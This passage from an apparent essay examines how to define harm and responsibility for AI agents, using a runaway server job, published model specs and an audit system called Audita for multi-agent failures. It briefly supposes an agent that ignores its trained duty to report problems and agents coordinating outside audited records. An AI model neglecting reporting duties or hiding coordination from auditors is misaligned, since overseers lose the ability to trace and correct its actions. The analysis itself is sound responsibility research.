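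"Caused" has the meaning of Halpern's 2015 definition, so we may hold other variables at their actual values. The event *strictly* harms the person if it also meets a third condition:

- H3: if X had been x′, with nothing else held fixed, the person would have been at least as well off as he actually was.

H1 separates harming someone from failing to benefit him. Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so H2 holds. But nothing entitled him to expect them, so the default utility is that of having no clubs, and H1 fails. If Robin were Batman's long-serving caddy and had received new clubs at the start of every season, the default would plausibly be that he gets them, and Batman would harm him by keeping them. Likewise, Beckers and colleagues think that a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States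 but not in European countries where waiters don't expect one. The two tipping cases can have the same equations and utilities, which makes them isomorphic, and the default utility distinguishes them.

H3 matters in an example about an autonomous car on a motorway. The car detects a stationary car ahead, which it would hit in 8 seconds, but its standard warning gives the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. It steers into the safety fence instead, and Bob is injured, though less badly than he would have been in the collision. Let his utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car. If we hold fixed the fact that it did not hit the other car, and suppose that it had not steered into the fence, Bob is unhurt. So if being unhurt is the default, steering into the fence harmed him. But H3 fails, because without the steering the cars would have collided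 and his utility would have been 0 rather than 0.5. The harm was therefore not strict, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified.

Bob replies that the car should have alerted him at once, because he could have swerved round the obstacle. This adds a third possible action to the model. If he is right about his driving, an alert would have prevented his injury, so H3 holds and the car strictly harmed him. The definition shows that they disagree about which actions were available and what would have followed from them, but it doesn't settle who is right.

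A default utility cannot distinguish doing harm from allowing it, because it describes the victim's position and not the agent's conduct. If staying alive is the default for both drowning victims, the pusher and the bystander each harm someone. Beckers and colleagues accept that failing to act can cause harm, so this result is not a problem for them. Richens and colleagues can separate the pusher from the bystander if the default action is to do nothing, but the doctor is excused under a different default action.

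Richens and colleagues report cases in which the definition from Beckers and colleagues attributes harm to harmless actions, and they point out that it can't handle continuous quantities such as a drug's dose. Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues let the modeller choose which causal paths to count in complicated cases, which makes it easier to tailor the result.

A designer could use both a default utility, to determine whether anyone was harmed, and a default action, to determine whether the agent did the harm or allowed it. If the doctor's default action is to prescribe nothing, then prescribing the drug as the guidelines recommend departs from that default and leaves the allergic patient below his default utility. She therefore does him harm, even if the guidelines excuse her.

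### What an agent's record reveals

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, return to counterfactual harm and ask how much an observer who sees only an AI system's actions and their outcomes can learn about the harm the system expects its decisions to cause. They assume that the system acts on an internal causal model that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in a familiar environment. Their measure of harm still takes the default decision as given.

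Observation can narrow down the expected harm of a treatment but not determine it. Suppose an observer knows only that half of untreated patients recover and that 80% of treated patients do. The observer can infer that the treatment's expected harm is at most 0.2, since no more than 20% of patients die after it. The expected harm could also be zero, if all of those patients would have died anyway. The same recovery rates fit both a treatment that never kills and one that kills a fifth of patients.

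Bellot and colleagues' other results are a reason not to use an agent's logs as its default. In one example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, and correctly predicts how well each works for its usual patients. A hospital then considers using it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two internal models fit all observations so far. For the new patients, the first predicts success rates of 20% for A and 80% for B, while the second predicts 80% for A and 40% for B. The system would choose B if it has the first model and A if it has the second, and an observer cannot tell from its record which it has. If the system learns only that something about the environment has changed, and not how, an observer cannot use its past behaviour to rule out any decision.

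### A runaway job

The choice of default is easiest to examine in a small example. An agent looks after a company's servers. A job that belongs to another team goes wrong and starts overwriting customer records. The agent could stop it but doesn't, and the records are lost. Let J be 1 if the job is running out of control, S be 1 if the agent stops it, and L be 1 if the company loses the data. The equation is

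L = J × (1 − S).

This equation has the same form as the lifeguard's. The actual values are J = 1 and S = 0, so the loss depends on the agent's omission, and the witness is the world where J = 1, S = 1 and L = 0. Under the cause rule, the agent does harm only if this world is at least as normal as the actual one.

If the agent's default action is to do nothing, S = 0 is normal. The witness is then less normal than the actual world, so the agent merely allows the loss.

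If past logs set the default, the verdict depends on what the agent has usually done. Suppose it has met 200 runaway jobs and stopped 190. Stopping them is then normal, so the agent does harm if it leaves this one alone. If it has stopped only 10 of the 200, leaving this one alone merely allows the loss. An agent that habitually neglects runaway jobs is therefore judged less harshly, as is the neighbour who usually breaks her promises.

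If the operator's policy sets the default, whether an agent does harm or allows it depends on what the operator wrote. Suppose an agent leaves another team's job running while it overwrites customer records. The agent does harm if the rule is "stop any job that is overwriting customer records", but allows harm if the rule is "never touch another team's jobs".

If a new agent has neither a record nor a policy, S has no normal value. The two worlds are then incomparable, so the witness is not at least as normal as the actual world, and the cause rule implies that the agent allows the loss. A default of no operation gives the same verdict, but here the verdict follows only because nobody has supplied a default. An operator could therefore get lenient verdicts by replacing the agent often and never writing a policy for it.

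The last column of the table gives the counterfactual harm of leaving the job running, if keeping the data is worth 1 and losing it 0. For the logs, the default is to stop jobs as often as the agent has in the past.

| Source of the default | Normal value of S | Cause rule | Counterfactual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No operation | 0 | Allows harm | 0 |
| Logs: stopped 190 of 200 | 1 | Does harm | 0.95 |
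| Logs: stopped 10 of 200 | 0 | Allows harm | 0.05 |
| Policy: stop such jobs | 1 | Does harm | 1 |
| Policy: leave other teams' jobs alone | 0 | Allows harm | 0 |
| New agent, no record or policy | None | Allows harm | Undefined |

Beckers and colleagues' definition gives the same answer in every row, because the answer depends on what the company was entitled to expect. The omission harmed the company if it could expect to keep its records, but nobody was harmed if the job was overwriting temporary files that were already due for deletion.

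The repair with two orderings also avoids most of this variation. It uses "no operation" to separate doing from allowing, so the agent allows the loss in all six rows, and its omission is also a cause only where the policy required it to stop the job. But these verdicts are stable only as long as "no operation" has a fixed meaning. If the engineers had built the server so that jobs stop unless the agent renews their permission every minute, the job would continue only because the agent kept renewing its permission. The equation would still be L = J × (1 − S), but "no operation" would give S = 1, and the agent would do harm by departing from it. The verdict would change because the engineers built the controls differently, possibly for reasons unrelated to responsibility.

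This may be right, since an agent that keeps renewing a job's permission helps keep the job running. But the operator should then choose the arrangement knowing that it affects later verdicts. It would also help to record what happens in each system the agent controls when the agent performs no operation.

Like Bob's car, the agent might have a third option, which is to alert someone. Let E be 1 if it alerts the operator and R be 1 if the operator would respond in time. The equation becomes

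L = J × (1 − max(S, E × R)).

If the operator was asleep, R = 0, and an alert would have made no difference. If R = 1, the loss depends on both the agent's failure to stop the job and its failure to send an alert. Under a policy that prohibits the agent from touching other teams' jobs but requires it to report problems, only the failure to send an alert is a cause of the loss. This policy is sensible when the agent can't be sure whether a job has gone wrong, because a mistaken alert does less harm than stopping a job that another team needs.

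### What developers tell their models to do

The rules that AI developers publish for their models' behaviour are policy norms. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), the most authoritative rules are the "root" rules, which neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override. OpenAI describes them as "mostly prohibitive". They require the model to avoid conduct that could contribute to catastrophic risks, directly cause physical harm, break the law or undermine the order of authority among instructions. If two root rules conflict, the model "should default to inaction".

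This ranks not doing harm above preventing it, at least at the highest level. It also has the practical advantage that an agent can obey any number of prohibitions at once by doing nothing, whereas two duties to prevent harm may require it to be in two places. But the advantage disappears if inaction has effects. An agent that must keep renewing the permission for a hospital's backup power cannot avoid harm by doing nothing, and a rule in favour of inaction does not determine whether it should let the permission lapse or keep renewing it.

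OpenAI's rules have required some actions as well as prohibiting others. The February 2025 version of its Model Spec, covered in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, included a rule that the model should try to prevent imminent real-world harm. A rule like this makes some failures to prevent harm abnormal, so under the repair they can be causes.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, organized around five values that include minimizing harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Whether that covers the runaway job depends on whether leaving it alone counts as an action. Another of the values, care, may be a clearer basis for a duty to act, because it includes following relevant professional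 norms. A competent system administrator who saw a job destroying customer records would at least tell someone.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the new version with the old one and picks out several changes that affect the default:

- Controlling and communicating side effects is now a user-level principle, so a user can explicitly override it. Before, it was a root rule.
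- The model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. An agent may not carelessly stop other teams' jobs because it suspects that the server is simulated.
- The model should not get round a prohibition by delegation or indirect action. This seems to cover an agent that, like Dalton with the museum's alarm, disables a safeguard so that someone else can do the damage.
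- The model should actively support attempts to correct it or shut it down.

Mowshowitz also says OpenAI's position is that the model should warn people who are making a mistake but leave the decision to them. If an operator adopted this as the general default, an agent would alert someone to the runaway job rather than ignore it or stop it on its own authority. A warning is less helpful if nobody can respond in time.

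Anthropic's approach makes the default harder to determine. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its model, Claude. To derive a default for S from a description of character, someone has to decide what an agent with that character would have done about the job, and reasonable people may disagree. A written rule about runaway jobs leaves less room for disagreement, though it covers fewer situations.

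The constitution also ties policy to frequency, because Anthropic uses it in training. If the training works, what Claude usually does will match what the company intends, and both norms will give the same default. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals. Suppose a developer's published rules require an agent to report runaway jobs, but after training it usually ignores them, and one of these jobs destroys data. The agent's silence is a cause of the loss if the rules set the default, but not if its usual behaviour does, because silence is then normal. Under the frequency norm, the agent would therefore be responsible for less harm the more thoroughly its training had failed.

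## Registered duties in audits of multi-agent systems

When several agents work together, an investigator must find out which of them caused an accident before deciding who did harm and who allowed it. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes an audit system for such cases, which applies Halpern's 2015 definition of causation to records of the messages that AI models, robots and human supervisors send one another. The system also relies on written duties, but doesn't use them the way a normality ordering does.

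### One culprit per failure

Most earlier research on such failures looked for a single culprit. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 failures from 127 systems of language-model agents. Three experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error. The decisive error is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The experts were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

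When Zhang and colleagues had language models judge the same logs, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. Newer methods are more accurate. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.3% and 50.0% for a method that picks out suspicious steps before a model judges the log.

Even a perfect score would not capture shared responsibility, because the benchmark has only one correct answer per failure. Du and Chen report that in 58.7% of the logs, an agent whose role was to check or direct the others stayed silent through the decisive error, and the label identifies a different agent.

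### From duties to degrees of responsibility

In Audita's causal model, every message an agent sent is a variable. An omission gets a variable only if someone had registered a duty to send the missing message. If a supervisor has a registered duty to halt a robot when a person comes near and she fails to halt it, the model includes her omission. If another agent could have halted the robot but had no registered duty to, the model excludes its omission, which therefore cannot be a cause. Blanchard and Schaffer similarly left the Queen's failure to water the flowers out of their model, but they relied on which possibilities people take seriously instead of a written list of duties.

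Audita then applies two tests. One, the production gate, checks whether a command's intended effect happened and contributed to the outcome. If a robot never carried out a dangerous command, the gate removes that command from the list of possible causes.

Next, Audita grades the remaining candidates. Let X\* be a smallest set of variables that counts as a cause under the 2015 definition, and W\* the set of variables held at their actual values in the test. The degree of responsibility is

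ρ = 1 / (|X\*| + |W\*|),

where |X\*| and |W\*| are the numbers of variables in the two sets. Each agent gets the highest degree of any such cause that includes its conduct. Finally, Audita re-runs the incident without each proposed cause to check that the risk of the accident really falls.

Suppose two planners each order a robot to speed up, and either order is enough to bring it dangerously close to a worker. Let A and B be 1 if the planners send their orders, and Y be 1 if the robot gets too close. The equation is

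Y = max(A, B).

The accident is prevented only if both orders are cancelled. So X\* contains both orders, W\* is empty, and each planner's degree is 1/(2 + 0) = 1/2. If a lock had stopped the second order from reaching the motor, the gate would remove that order, and the first planner's degree would be 1.

Now suppose a planner properly orders a robot to move, a worker walks into its path, and the supervisor never sends the required halt. Let C be 1 if the planner orders the movement and H be 1 if the halt is missing. The equation is

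Y = min(C, H).

Changing either variable prevents the accident, so each has a degree of 1/(1 + 0) = 1. Of the two, only the supervisor breached a duty. The table assumes that both orders to speed up broke a registered speed limit.

| Case | Agent | Degree | Breached a duty? | Culpable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sufficient orders | Each planner | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| Halt never sent | Supervisor | 1 | Yes | Yes |
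| Halt never sent | Planner | 1 | No | No |
| Same accident, no registered duty to halt | Supervisor | No variable | No | No |
| Same accident, no registered duty to halt | Planner | 1 | No | No |

### What the degree measures

The grading comes from Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame*, which defines an event's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that event. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch sides before the outcome depends on any one vote, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each voter on the winning side has a degree of 1.

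The two formulas can differ in cases of preemption. In the poisoning with a backup assassin, the death depends on the first assassin's act if we hold the backup's inaction fixed. Chockler and Halpern count only variables that change, so the first assassin's degree is 1. Audita's formula also counts variables held fixed, which would give him 1/2. The difference does not affect the cases that Du and Chen test, because once the gate has removed preempted commands, W\* can always be empty.

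These degrees need not add up to 1. If ten agents each send an order sufficient to cause the accident, each has a degree of 1/10. But if ten supervisors all fail to send a halt, and any one halt would have prevented the accident, each has a degree of 1. An operator therefore cannot reduce each agent's responsibility for an omission by giving more agents the same duty.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticizes the measure for ignoring how many of the smallest sets an agent belongs to. Suppose one agent's order is enough to cause an accident, and two other agents' weaker orders are enough only together. To prevent the accident, we must cancel the strong order and either of the weak ones, so there are two smallest sets. All three agents get 1/2, although the agent who gave the strong order belongs to both sets and each of the others belongs to only one.

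### How well it works

Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems. Three solvers worked on each problem, and an aggregator had a duty to combine their answers by a stated rule. In 138 of 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible.

They also built CulpaBench, a benchmark of more than 1,000 simulated robot incidents based partly on 42 public accident records. The table gives the total difference between the reported and correct degrees, so lower is better. Shapley values are a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors.

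| Method | Mathematics teams | CulpaBench average |
|---|---|---|
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Language-model judge given the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 | 0.452 |

On the mathematics problems, Audita's error was less than a third of the judge's. A version without access to the correct answers did slightly better, with an error of 0.159. But with the smallest model tested, Shapley values were more accurate than Audita (0.041 against 0.111).

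The judges did worst when no agent was responsible. In 300 simulated accidents with no culprit, they blamed an agent every time, even though their instructions allowed the answer "none". Audita blamed no one. In another 74 incidents, a robot injured a maintenance worker because a supervisor had not sent a required halt. Audita identified the omission every time. The judges blamed an innocent agent in 67% to 100% of runs unless the list of suspects included the supervisor.

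These comparisons favour Audita because the correct answers use the same definition of responsibility and the same registered duties as Audita does. The perfect score on CulpaBench shows that the program applies the definition correctly, but not that the definition captures what people mean by responsibility. Audita also needs to re-run incidents. On the Who&When logs, where it could not do this, it identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for judges using the same model.

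### Why a compliant agent is never culpable

Audita reports duty, breach, causation and harm separately, as in the law of negligence. An agent is culpable only if it breached a duty and its degree of responsibility is above zero. Du and Chen prove that Audita never finds an agent culpable if it followed its registered duties, whatever the other agents did. It must be possible to check each duty from the agent's own messages and omissions and the inputs it received, without knowing the correct answer or relying on what others say about it. Their guarantees also rest on three assumptions:

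- Investigators can re-run the system exactly.
- Agents influence one another only through recorded messages.
- Nobody steals the keys that agents use to sign messages, so a signature shows who wrote a message.

Du and Chen acknowledge that the theorem holds by construction, since a breach is part of the definition of culpability. They also prove that no standard of the permitted kind can both clear every compliant agent and catch every agent whose wrong answer caused a failure. A solver may follow every duty, reason consistently and still get a wrong answer that causes a failure, in which case the standard would have to both clear and catch it. Audita clears the solver.

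### Duties outside the test of dependence

Halpern and Hitchcock use a normality ordering to put norms inside the causal test, and they call Chockler and Halpern's measure "quite different in spirit". In Audita, duties determine which omissions become variables and whether an agent committed a breach, but the test of dependence does not take into account how normal each world is.

One advantage is that acting properly does not make an agent less of a cause. Under the cause rule, a hangman who obeys a court merely allows the prisoner to die. In a model like Audita's, his act would have a degree of 1 but would not breach a duty. An agent also cannot lower its degree by neglecting its duty so often that neglect becomes normal.

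The separation is incomplete because Audita also uses the duty to determine what the supervisor would have done instead. It runs her registered policy on the sensor reports and inserts the resulting halt, so the duty works somewhat like the default action in a measure of harm. If the robot could not have stopped in time even with that halt, she breached her duty but did not cause the accident.

Audita's model also distinguishes acts from omissions, using one kind of variable for messages and another for missing messages. We can therefore say that the planner helped cause the accident and the supervisor allowed it, even though both have a degree of 1. This is close to the repair with two orderings, which uses duties to decide which allowings are causes without turning them into doings. But under that repair, a passer-by with no duty to attempt a rescue still allows the death. Audita leaves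 an agent with no registered duty out of the analysis, even if it watched the worker walk into danger and could easily have stopped the robot. It therefore treats that agent the same as one in another building.

Du and Chen exclude damage that builds up gradually, with no definite moment when it becomes an accident. Audita also misses influence outside the recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination outside the record, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility, though it did not assign too much to anyone else.

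### Who writes the duties

Du and Chen take the list of duties as given. When they changed only the duty standard and kept the causal facts fixed, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that every verdict should be reported with the duty standard used to reach it.

The operator will often write the duties and may also be a defendant. It can keep omissions out of the verdict by registering no duties, like the hospital that stops assigning patients to doctors. Failing to register duties is also an omission, but it can count only if someone has already registered a duty to write adequate ones. At least some duties therefore have to come from outside the organization. One possible source is the legal standard of care, which determines how careful a person or company must be to avoid negligence.

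Legal scholars disagree about what this standard should measure for AI agents. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that requires developers to build agents that ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, show how uncertain their advice is, and check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goals. It also requires the developer or deployer to keep tamper-evident logs.

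In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao thinks the developer or deployer may be liable if the system could make such a commitment without a spending cap or the user's confirmation. In Audita, the agent's message would be a cause of the loss, but there would be no breach unless someone had registered a duty to ask first.

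Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes judging negligence by injury rates instead of safeguards. An AI system would be negligent if it caused injuries at a higher rate than the combined rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same thing. Suppose human drivers cause 4 injuries per million miles and AI drivers cause 2. If humans drive 90% of the miles, the combined rate is 3.8, and a system with a rate of 3 is not negligent. If AI systems later drive 90% of the miles, the combined rate falls to 2.2, and the same system becomes negligent even though its own rate is still 3.

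This standard can identify a dangerous system even if nobody wrote down the duty it neglected. But it does not show whether the system did anything wrong in a particular accident. It also could not be a registered duty in Audita, because an agent's own messages and inputs do not contain everyone else's injury rates.

Courts may prefer to settle the standard case by case. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* describes a British legal panel's draft view that whether someone met the standard depends heavily on the facts, and that expert evidence and industry guidance play a key part. A court could then recognize a duty nobody had written down, but the agents' operator would be less sure beforehand what it had to do.

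There is also disagreement about who owes the duties. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, looks for principles in agency law, which governs people who act on others' behalf. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Christina Lee argues that developers fall outside agency law's existing categories, so courts have no clear basis for imposing certain duties on them. The British panel would often treat an AI system as a tool of whoever controls it. This disagreement matters for Audita because finding a software agent culpable does not determine which company should pay.

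Yao and Audita also differ on missing records. Yao would let courts hold incomplete logs against whoever controlled the logging. Audita reports a range of possible degrees when messages are missing, and the missing evidence alone cannot establish a breach.

Even a written duty may be impossible to fulfil. An article in JOLT Digest criticizes laws that require human oversight without ensuring that the human can monitor the system effectively. It uses the Learned Hand formula from negligence law, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss. Suppose a supervisor for a group of robots costs $50,000 a year and would reduce the yearly chance of a $5 million accident by 2 percentage points. The expected saving is $100,000, so the operator should employ her. If the robots move too fast for her to react, the saving is zero. Registering a duty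 to halt them would then make her culpable on paper without making anyone safer, unless the audit also checked whether she could have halted them in time.
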